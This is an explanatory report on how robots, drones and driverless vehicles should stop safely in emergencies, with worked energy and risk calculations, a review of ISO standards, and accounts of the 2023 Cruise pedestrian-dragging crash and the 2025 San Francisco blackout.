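A robot arm can drop what it is holding when an emergency stop cuts its power. An electromagnet releases its load when the current stops, and a vacuum gripper may release its load when the pump stops. A 10-kilogram part that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 147 joules of energy. Designers can avoid this by using springs to hold the gripper closed, or a valve to trap the vacuum. The arm itself needs brakes that engage when the power goes off, or it will sink under its own weight.

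However, brakes can trap a person. If the arm has pressed somebody against a table, a category 0 or 1 stop holds it there with no motor power to move it away. Rescuers may have to release the brakes by hand, and a heavy arm could then sink further onto the person unless they support it first. A category 2 stop would keep the motors powered so the arm could back away, but the controller would have to calculate which direction frees the person. It is better to limit the arm's force so that it cannot pin anyone hard.

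A walking robot can fall after a category 0 stop. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that this fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. He recommends graded responses such as slowing down, rerouting or pausing.

FORT sells safety systems and would benefit from demand for more elaborate ones, but that doesn't change the physics. The proposal's weakness is that every extra response requires software to judge the situation correctly, while a power cut requires almost nothing to work.

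A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base and parking brakes can lose power without falling. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. A company that doesn't need its robot to climb stairs can avoid most of the problem by buying a wheeled one.

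### The energy of a falling humanoid

For a 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the energy available in a fall is

*E* = *mgh* = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules

By comparison, an arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules at 1 m/s. The 530 joules is an upper estimate for a robot that topples from standing. Its centre of mass comes to rest perhaps 10 centimetres above the floor, which leaves about 470 joules, and bending joints absorb some of that. Only part of the rest would go into a person the robot hit.

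The mass is typical of current humanoid models, which average 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, according to the Chinese news report *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (凤凰网, 2026). If its centre of mass were at the same height, it would have about 1,140 joules of potential energy.

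When a robot topples, its head hits hardest. If the robot is rigid, 1.8 metres tall, has its mass spread evenly and pivots about its feet, the top of its head reaches the floor at roughly 7 m/s (26 km/h). The fallen body covers only about one square metre of floor, but it can fall in any direction, so it could strike anyone within a circle of about 10 square metres. Outstretched arms, a stumbling step or a thrown load make the circle larger.

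People nearby would have little time to get out of the way. In a simple model, the robot is a mass on a stiff rod that starts to topple from a lean of 5 degrees. The robot takes about 0.75 seconds to reach 30 degrees and only another 0.35 seconds to hit the floor. A robot whose knees buckle falls differently and may hit the floor sooner.

A robot's fall can continue to cause harm after the impact. The IEEE study group warns that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath. Nearly all the models it surveyed have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. If the power is off, the robot cannot get up, so somebody has to lift it.

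### Crouching, stepping, falling softly and keeping people away

| Response | What still has to work | Main danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Crouch or sit, then cut the power | Leg motors, balance sensors, battery, controller | Moving knees and hips, or a failure halfway down |
| Step to regain balance | All of these, plus free floor and enough grip | The robot moves towards somebody or treads on them |
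| Predict the fall and soften it | Balance sensors and some of the motors | The robot still lands on whoever is there |
| Keep people outside the fall area | Walls, or reliable detection of people | Somebody gets inside unnoticed |

If the robot crouches, lowering its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 metres, a later fall releases half as much energy, about 265 joules, and the robot can strike a smaller area. This is a category 1 stop because the motors lower the robot before the safety circuit cuts the power.

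Agility has adopted this approach. The company told Bloomberg that Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

That shows the robot can perform the movement, but not how often it detects the person in time. Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. Those hours provide little evidence about working beside people, because the earlier Digit models had to stay behind barriers and Digit 5 is not due to ship until 2027.

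Crouching does not suit every emergency. If the robot's hand has caught somebody's sleeve, crouching pulls that person down with it. On a staircase there may be no room to crouch. A cold battery's voltage could collapse under load, cutting the power halfway through the movement. Designers therefore need to set a time limit after which the power goes off even if the robot has not finished crouching, and accept that it may then fall.

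Stepping is how a walking robot normally recovers from a push. In a standard simplified model, the foot must land ahead of the centre of mass by

*x* = *v* √(*h*/*g*)

where *v* is the speed of the centre of mass and *h* its height. At 1 m/s and 0.9 metres, *x* is 0.3 metres, an easy step. At 3 m/s it is 0.9 metres, which few robots of this size could reach in one stride. Stepping is useful before an emergency stop or as part of one, but it is a poor response to a person standing close, since the free floor the robot needs may be where that person is.

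When a robot can't avoid falling, it can still control how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) combined a network that predicts falls with a second that takes over and lands the robot on its sturdier parts. In tests with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, this cut peak contact forces by about two thirds compared with unprotected falls.

However, the researchers trained it to protect the robot's head and hands. A landing that spares the robot's head might put its torso on a child. A softer impact would probably help a bystander too, but the robot could choose to fall away from people only if it knew where they were. There is also little time to act. In the model above, a predictor that recognised the fall only at 30 degrees would have about a third of a second.

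Keeping people away works even if every motor fails, but it takes a lot of space. Suppose a scanner cuts the power when somebody approaches, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to respond and 1.1 seconds to fall. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 metres in that time. Adding the robot's height of 1.8 metres gives a separation of 3.7 metres before any allowances, so the robot needs a clear circle of at least 43 square metres.

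Walls reduce the area because they keep people back. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complained to Bloomberg about having to surround every robot with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those dimensions are in feet, each cell covers about 19 square metres, and cells for 150 robots would cover about 2,800 square metres. A safety filter like that of Yamaguchi and colleagues can also keep the robot away from people, provided they appear on its map.

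The most defensible choice for a humanoid near people is therefore to slow down early, crouch, and cut the power once the robot is low or the time limit has passed. Category 0 is still the right stop for a robot that is already sitting or lying down, or whose controller is driving its limbs dangerously. Neither the Digit 5 demonstration nor *SafeFall* measured injuries to bystanders, so this ranking is based more on mechanics than on experiments with people or crash-test dummies.

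### Drones: hover, return, land or parachute

A multirotor drone cannot safely lose power in flight. A 5-kilogram drone that falls 50 metres gains about 2,450 joules of kinetic energy, minus any energy lost to air resistance. Drone failsafes therefore keep the motors running for as long as they can, and the best failsafe depends on what has failed.

| Failure | Usual choice | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
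| Brief loss of the radio link | Hover | A position fix and spare battery |
| Lasting loss of the radio link | Return | A position fix, a clear route and enough battery |
| Low battery | Land nearby | Clear ground below |
| Loss of satellite navigation | Land, or hover using cameras | Height measurement and a visible ground pattern |
| Loss of a motor or of flight control | Parachute | Enough height and a separate trigger |

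A drone that loses its connection can hover to give the link time to recover, but hovering uses up the battery. Flying home can fail because of wind. A drone 2 kilometres away that flies at 10 m/s needs 200 seconds to get home in calm air, but 500 seconds against a 6 m/s headwind. A failsafe that ignores the wind could start a return flight that the battery cannot finish, when landing at once would have been safer.

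Landing is a poor choice over a crowd or a motorway. A drone without a position fix also drifts with the wind as it lands. If it descends 50 metres at 2 m/s in a 3 m/s wind, it could come down 75 metres downwind.

A parachute is for a drone that can no longer fly. If it slows the 5-kilogram drone to 5 m/s, the energy at landing is about 63 joules instead of 2,450. A parachute may be useless at low height, because the canopy needs time to open and the drone drops about 5 metres in the first second of free fall. The system must stop the rotors before it releases the parachute, or they can tangle the lines. A wind of 8 m/s would carry the drone 80 metres sideways during a 10-second descent.

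Cutting the motors is still right in a few cases. If a drone has landed on somebody or tangled in their clothing, its spinning rotors are the main hazard. If a drone is flying out of control towards an airport, dropping it onto an empty field may be the least harmful option.

### The standards for walking and service robots

The 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 cover industrial robots but do not deal with balance. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a proposal for a new standard, explains that balancing robots in factories fall into a gap because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not apply in factories.

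The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. In June 2026, ISO listed the standard at stage 30.20, meaning the committee was reviewing a draft.

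The scope covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it leaves out homes and shops, where people expect to meet humanoids. It also excludes hazards from extreme climates and freezer work, which would matter for a walking version of the cold-store robot. Part 2 will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

Manufacturers have a strong role in drafting the rules. Tech Briefs reported in 2025 that the leaders of the US delegation included staff of Boston Dynamics and Agility, with Agility's Kevin Reese as project leader. Manufacturers know the machines best, but they also sell products that the rules will cover.

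ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those in homes. In June 2026 its revision, which will replace the 2014 edition, was a final draft awaiting formal approval, at stage 50.00 (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*). The 2024 draft has clauses on stopping, braking, stability control and moving a robot in an emergency. It added cybersecurity and the use of lifts, and no longer covers robots that carry people (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024)).

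IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) criticises the revision for setting no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of human-robot collaboration. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, explains in an interview that a robot changes what people do, and their behaviour changes what the robot perceives and does next. Testing the machine alone would miss the hazards this creates, such as an elderly person tripping while stepping back from a crouching robot.

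The 2024 draft contains mandatory performance requirements for safety functions and clauses on verification, so the criticism would be too broad if applied to the whole standard. A separate ISO report describes test methods for robots under ISO 13482, but it lets the manufacturer decide which tests are necessary and what settings to use (ISO). Two companies could therefore test how their robots respond to a person in quite different ways. Lee's narrower point, that there are no binding criteria for hazards created by the interaction itself, is harder to dispute.

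ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them, so enforcement is up to governments. The 2024 draft has an annex linking its requirements to the EU's new machinery regulation, which would give the standard legal weight in Europe. Research may not supply the missing criteria soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, cybersecurity or social effects.

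## Should a failing driverless vehicle brake at once, stop in its lane or pull over?

A stopped car is stable, so the danger comes mostly from other traffic and depends on how hard the car brakes and where it stops. A driverless car that can still steer and detect its surroundings should usually pull over. If it can no longer steer or detect what is beside it, it should brake moderately and stop where it can. If it has just hit somebody, it should stay where it is until a person has checked that it is safe to move, because pulling over could do more harm than any other choice.

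### The three maneuvers in ISO 23793-1

The standard *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sorts the minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) of cars and other light vehicles into three types. The table shows what each type requires.

| Type | Steering | Sensing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: straight stop | Wheels held straight | At least the road directly ahead | Brakes and lights for a few seconds |
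| 2: in-lane stop | Enough to follow the lane | Lane markings or a stored path, and traffic ahead | Brakes, steering and a computer for a few seconds |
| 3: road-shoulder stop | Enough to change lanes | Traffic ahead, beside and behind, and free space at the roadside | All of these plus the motor, perhaps for a minute or more |

A straight stop is still possible when much of the car has failed, but it suits only a straight road. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that travels a distance *d* in a straight line drifts about *d*²/2*R* from its lane's path. At 50 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 24 metres, so on a bend with a 200-metre radius the car drifts about 1.5 metres. That takes it partly out of its lane, because a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it braked at 2 m/s², it would travel 48 metres and drift almost 6 metres, which could put it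 in the path of oncoming traffic.

Under the standard, an MRM is meant to stop the car "in the safest achievable way", which may not be the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in a lane, if this reduces the risk. Once the maneuver has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal driving by itself. Collision avoidance continues separately, so a car that is pulling over can still brake hard for a child who runs into the road.

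ISO distinguishes minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) from a failure mitigation strategy, the vehicle's last resort when the automated driving system can no longer control it. Brettin and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposal on remote operation, arguing that a car that stops without analyzing its surroundings has not performed an MRM. The car may reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), but a car may also reach one through any other maneuver.

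ISO 23793-1 sets requirements and tests only for the first two types. A second part will cover the road-shoulder stop, which usually leaves a car in the best place, but ISO has not finished it. ISO registered the project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still cite it as a draft in 2026.

### Braking limits and warnings

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles both set a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during the maneuver. Both allow harder braking after a severe failure. They also require the car to warn other road users, normally with its hazard lights. Under the UN regulation, the lights must come on when the maneuver starts.

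A car braking at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and 7 seconds and 96 metres from 100 km/h. Most cars can brake about twice as hard on dry asphalt, so the 4 m/s² limit gives drivers behind more time. Whether they have enough depends on how closely they are following and how quickly they react.

### When the driver behind has no warning

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a remotely driven car that loses its connection while another vehicle is behind it. Nothing on board can take over the driving, so the car brakes to a standstill.

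The team at the Technical University of Braunschweig used drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street. They picked out every moment at which one vehicle was clearly following another, which gave them about 186,000 starting scenes. In each scene, the front car braked at 3.41 m/s², and the driver behind responded after a fixed reaction time.

Two models represent that driver. In the simpler one, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after the reaction time. In the other, the intelligent driver model, the driver adjusts braking to the speed and the gap. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision, with the simpler model's result first.

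| Reaction time | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8% and 9% | 1% and 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% and 47% | 6% and 7% |
| 2 s | 49% and 73% | 19% and 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% and 86% | 37% and 83% |

Earlier research that the team cites uses 2 seconds to cover the overwhelming majority of drivers, and American road designers assume 2.5.

A short calculation shows why gentler braking helps so much. When both cars brake equally hard from 50 km/h, a 2-second reaction uses up 28 metres of the gap, more than many drivers leave in a city. If the front car brakes half as hard as the one behind, the gap shrinks by only

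½*bτ*²

where *b* is the following car's deceleration and *τ* the reaction time, as long as the front car is still moving when the two speeds become equal. With the simulation's values, this is 6.8 metres.

But gentler braking lengthens the front car's stopping distance from 28 to 57 metres, and nobody is steering it. The simulation left out steering and everything ahead of the front car, so it cannot show whether gentler braking is safer overall.

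The percentages are shares of starting scenes, not crash rates. The team did not estimate how often connections fail or how often another vehicle follows closely, and many scenes show the same two vehicles a fraction of a second apart. All the scenes come from one stretch of road, and the following cars had no automatic emergency braking. The paper's formula for the intelligent driver model contains a distance where the original model has a difference in speed. This may be a misprint, but it is a reason to trust the simpler model's figures more.

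Even so, the results raise doubts about the legal limit. The front car in the simulation braked more gently than the 4 m/s² that the regulations allow, so a car could comply and still brake too hard for the traffic behind it. Better brakes on the following car would not necessarily help. When both cars braked at 6.5 m/s² and the following driver reacted in 1 second, 10% of scenes still ended in a collision.

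Brettin and colleagues point out that a driver can often anticipate braking at a red light or in fog, but cannot see that the car ahead has lost its connection. An earlier warning might therefore help. If the car switched on its hazard lights one second before braking, and the driver behind reacted to them, a 2-second reaction would work like a 1-second one, and the simpler model's collision share would fall from 49% to 8%. However, the car would travel another 14 metres at full speed, which is reasonable only if the road ahead is known to be clear.

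An empty robotaxi can still endanger other people. A lorry that hits it could injure its own driver or push the robotaxi onto the pavement. If the lorry stops in time, the car behind may hit it.

Automated cars have already braked unnecessarily because of traffic behind them. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) reports that Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled 1,194 driving systems because their software could make a car brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

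### A rule for comparing maneuvers

A pull-over takes longer than an in-lane stop and may involve crossing other lanes, but the car is then less exposed while it waits for help. To compare the two, engineers can add the risk of the maneuver to the risk of standing still:

total risk = *m* + *st*

Here *m* is the probability of a collision during the maneuver, *s* is the probability per minute that something hits the stopped car, and *t* is the number of minutes until somebody clears it.

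In an invented example where all collisions are equally severe, an in-lane stop carries a 0.5% collision risk during the maneuver and 0.2% for each minute afterwards. If the car stands for 20 minutes, the total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.5%. Pulling over carries a 1% risk during the maneuver and 0.01% for each minute at the roadside, for a total of 1.2% over the same period. The maneuver is twice as risky as stopping in the lane, but pulling over is still the better choice unless the risk of the maneuver exceeds 4.3%.

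| Time until cleared | In-lane stop | Pulling over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.9% | 1.02% |
| 20 minutes | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 60 minutes | 12.5% | 1.6% |

With these figures, the in-lane stop is better only if the car can move again within about 2.6 minutes. A company whose remote staff answer within seconds could sensibly choose differently from one that has to send a tow truck.

When severities differ, each term needs a weight. If collisions with the stopped car count four times as much on a motorway because traffic there is twice as fast, the total for 20 minutes in the lane rises to the equivalent of 16.5%. Kröger and Brettin likewise consider a stop in a motorway lane much more dangerous than one on a city street, where speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. Their ranking is only illustrative because they had no measured risks to base it on.

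The formula also includes only collisions with the car. Engineers would need to add the harm from blocking an ambulance and the risk to passengers who climb out beside fast traffic.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The risk of pulling over can be far above 4.3%. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped beneath it.

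Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two firms' reports. Neither firm set out to judge Cruise's safety engineering, and Exponent's published analysis is partly redacted.

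At 9.29 pm, the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light that had just turned green, with the robotaxi in the lane next to the kerb. A woman walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction against a "do not walk" signal. The robotaxi predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, and it accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

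| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman could meet, but its software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without having braked |
| −2.0 s | The robotaxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.8 s | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead; it is travelling at 30 km/h and speeds up slightly |
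| −0.25 s | It sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel runs over her about a quarter of a second later |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

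The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

According to Exponent's analysis, as Koopman reports it, the Cruise robotaxi would not have touched her if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. It braked hard only after the first impact, which Cruise described as unavoidable in its public summary.

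The pull-over was a separate error. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined the car's response to a crash based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would pull over in many cases and stay put in others. The subsystem misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact and triggered a pull-over.

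A map error contributed. According to Cruise, the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Under the comparison rule, the maneuver put the woman at extreme risk and could hardly have reduced the risk posed by standing still.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was largely a case of functional insufficiency. The lidars had a poor view of the area right next to the car. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

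The car could have dragged her up to 30 metres. Luu writes, in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, that it stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning on her leg and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a broken sensor. An earlier wrong diagnosis had caused the pull-over.

Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. One of them reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, so the staff would probably have kept the car still if it had waited for an answer. At the invented rate, waiting a minute in the lane would have added 0.2% to the risk.

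Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If he is right, this would explain why the car waited only a twentieth of a second.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would have anywhere from one such collision every two years to five a year.

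Cruise's handling of the crash also did lasting damage. Its staff did not point out the dragging when they briefed federal and state regulators the next morning, and connection problems disrupted the video that showed it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

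### The right default depends on why the vehicle stopped

The robotaxi's pull-over was disastrous because the car had misclassified the incident. Pulling over might have been a reasonable response to a scrape along its side.

The comparison rule can include the probability *p* that somebody is under the car. Suppose that pulling over is certain to cause harm if somebody is there, and otherwise has the 1.2% total risk from the example. The risk of pulling over is then about 1.2% + 99% × *p*, which exceeds the 4.5% risk of staying in the lane once *p* is above 3.3%. Pulling over therefore makes sense only if the probability that nobody is under the car is at least about 97%, and the threshold is higher still if being dragged is worse than the average collision.

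Koopman reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. Before the car moves, its software or a remote operator should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car.

Other causes call for other defaults.

| Why the vehicle has to stop | Sensible default | Reason to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Fog is thickening, but everything works | Pull over early | The car can no longer make out the roadside |
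| The sensors on the right fail | Stop in the lane | There is a safe place on the left, where it can still see |
| The steering fails | Straight stop with moderate braking | An obstacle ahead requires harder braking |
| A remotely driven car loses its connection | Pull over if an onboard system can do so | Without such a system, brake moderately |
| The car has hit something it cannot identify | Stay put until a person has checked | Fire, or a position on a railway line |

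Pulling over after a fault can increase the danger even if nobody is under the car. Kröger and Brettin warn that a damaged car heading for the shoulder could swerve into the next lane and end up somewhere more dangerous. If the car sets off again after standing still for a while, it may also confuse drivers who expected it to stay there.

ISO 23793-1 does not cover how a vehicle detects failures or decides to start a maneuver, because so many events can trigger one and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A car that often misjudges why it is stopping could therefore pass the standard's tests for an in-lane stop.

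### Shoulders and refuge lanes

A car can pull over only if it has space to stop. Under ISO's definition, a road shoulder gives vehicles with a problem a place outside the traffic and lets emergency vehicles get past a jam. A robotaxi parked there may therefore be safe from the cars behind it but delay an ambulance.

A vehicle that pulls over can still block traffic. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 case in which several driverless cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

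Some motorways have no continuous shoulder. Parts of Britain's network instead have emergency areas, which are short refuge lanes set back from the traffic at intervals. If refuges are 1.6 kilometres apart, a car that has just passed one needs almost two minutes to reach the next at 15 m/s. A car that has detected fog ahead can easily drive that far, but one running on a small backup battery may not. A camera may not show where the refuge is or whether it is occupied until the car is close, so a map and live traffic data would help.

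The lack of good stopping places might be a reason to keep automated cars off some roads. Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the operational design domain (ODD) to places where an MRM can end with acceptable risk. A car would then avoid a long tunnel or a narrow bridge even if it could normally drive through. They also suggest letting a failing car continue to a better stopping place, which takes longer than an ordinary MRM.

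Building more refuges would reduce the need for either measure and would also help human drivers who break down. It would do little in city centres, where the nearest free space is often a bus stop, a loading bay or a fire station entrance. A planner that checks only for a gap long enough for the car would treat all three as acceptable places to stop.

### Passenger buttons and human takeover

A passenger may smell smoke or feel ill when the software has detected nothing wrong. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a means for occupants to request a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The car receives the request and searches for a place to stop. The control does not have to act directly on the machine, as the red emergency stop button on a factory robot does.

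This is sensible on a motorway, where a frightened passenger could otherwise cause the kind of unexpected braking that the Braunschweig team simulated. But the delay can also be dangerous, for example if the car is on fire. At 100 km/h, a car that takes a minute to reach a refuge travels 1.7 kilometres. A designer could offer two controls, one for pulling over and one for stopping in the lane with moderate braking. Under stress, however, some passengers would press the wrong one, and others would stop in the lane to avoid a longer walk.

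In a Level 3 car, the person at the wheel may take over instead. UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives them at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins the maneuver, although the car may begin it immediately after a severe failure.

ISO 23793-1 also includes a test in which a person takes over during the maneuver. If the car brakes from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² and the driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, they take control at 28 km/h in a fast lane. They then have to decide whether to accelerate, steer for the shoulder or let the car finish stopping, and they can choose well only if the display shows what has failed. A driver who sees only a general fault warning after a collision might drive on without looking under the car.

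Designers also have to prevent accidental takeovers. Kröger and Brettin call for controls that do not switch off the automation when an occupant merely touches them. If the system requires a firm pull on the steering wheel, a knee bumping it will not interrupt a pull-over, but a driver who needs to intervene must pull just as hard.

### A fixed order or a choice for each situation?

A manufacturer could rank the ways its cars stop, from most to least preferred: in a refuge, on the shoulder, in the lane, or in a straight line. The car would take the first option that its remaining steering, sensors and power allow. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that favours a hierarchy of stopping conditions.

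A fixed order is easier to test, because engineers can check in advance which option follows from each combination of faults. Police officers and other drivers can learn what to expect. A fixed order also leaves few decisions to software that may already be impaired.

Under ISO 23793-1, the system selects the type of stop that best suits the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and it can switch to another type during the maneuver. A car heading for the shoulder could therefore stop in its lane if a cyclist appeared alongside. This flexibility is a clear advantage when the preferred stopping place is full, or when help is so close that a short in-lane stop is safer.

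Both sides can cite the Cruise crash. The robotaxi chose its response to suit the situation, but it chose wrongly because it had misclassified the collision. A fixed order that put pulling over first would have produced the same result. A rule to stay put after any collision until a person had checked would have prevented the dragging. The car could have applied this rule without working out the direction of the impact or identifying the woman, because it only needed to detect that it had hit something, which it did.

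The better design is therefore a fixed order of options, with a few overriding rules that depend on simple, reliable signals. The software could depart from the order only when it had good evidence that another option was safer. Doubt would be a reason not to move after a collision, but in fog it would be a reason to pull over sooner, while the car could still find the shoulder.

This design would sometimes block traffic needlessly, since most cars that hit an unidentified object have hit a branch or debris. The rule to stay put also needs exceptions for situations where standing still is deadly, such as on a railway crossing or during a fire. The car can identify a crossing from a stored map even when its cameras are useless, but it needs a dedicated sensor or a passenger's report to detect a fire.

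## What happens after the stop, and when a whole fleet stops at once?

A stopped car still has to get off the road. Somebody has to find out why it stopped, check whether it can drive, and decide whether it should resume its trip, drive slowly to a better place to stop, or wait for a tow truck. For a single car, this may take a remote operator a few minutes. When hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, they all need help from the same operators, and they can block the streets that ambulances and tow trucks use.

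### Leaving the minimal risk condition

Kröger and Brettin studied what happens to privately owned automated cars after a stop and found no detailed procedure in the rules of the EU, Germany, Switzerland or the United States. Under the EU regulation, a car may leave its minimal risk condition (MRC) only after its self-checks, a person on board or a remote operator confirms that the cause of the stop has gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the car resumes.

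In Germany, the remote operator approves a maneuver that the car proposes, or suggests another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, a driver has to come to the car if it cannot drive away by itself. The rules do not cover cases where the fault persists or the car has lost only some of its functions, such as backup power.

A single procedure is unlikely to suit every case. The causes in the table come from Kröger and Brettin's list of nearly 30, but the checks and next steps are illustrative.

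| Why the car stopped | What to check | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| A fog bank, which has since cleared | Visibility, and water on the sensors | Resume the trip |
| One of two power supplies failed | Charge in the other supply, brakes, steering | Limp to the next exit or car park |
| The radio link dropped out | Whether the car can drive safely without it | Resume, or send a driver |
| The car hit something | The space under and around it, then the damage | Stay until a person has looked |
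| A passenger grabbed the controls | The passenger, then the controls | Talk to the passenger before moving |

The operator gets most information from the stopped car. If the car stopped because its cameras failed, the operator may be unable to see whether the road beside it is clear. Some operators look after several cars and may suddenly have to solve a difficult problem after hours with little to do. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely under these conditions, although they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

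Driving a damaged vehicle to a safer place is not always worth the risk. Suppose a damaged car on a motorway shoulder can drive at only 40 km/h and the next exit is 2 kilometres away, a three-minute trip. In the earlier invented example, a stationary car had a collision risk of 0.2% per minute in a lane and 0.01% per minute on the shoulder. If driving slowly in the lane is as dangerous as standing in it, the trip carries a 0.6% risk, the same as an hour on the shoulder. The car should therefore stay on the shoulder if a tow truck can arrive within the hour. A car standing in the lane reaches that risk after three minutes, so it has much more reason to move.

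Even a car with no faults may be safer staying on the shoulder than pulling out from a standstill into fast traffic. The operator's connection could also fail during the move and leave the car somewhere more dangerous. Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk, and Kröger and Brettin warn that the operator's choice could then raise legal problems.

Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the causes in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, using chains of yes-or-no questions. Many chains ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with part of its driving system defective. The method gives no probabilities, so it shows what operators may face but not how often. They conclude that remote operators and staff on the road will be indispensable at least while automated cars are being introduced.

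Human help is harder to provide for a fleet. If every stopped car needs help from a person, one shared cause can create hundreds of tasks within minutes. Kröger and Brettin also note that a road shoulder may not have room for several cars.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waits at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

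Waymo at first declined to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city responded with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two accounts.

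| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.18 pm | Firefighters set out for the burning substation. A Waymo car blocks traffic there, and they have to move it to let other units in |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
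| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire. A Waymo car blocks one of the units |
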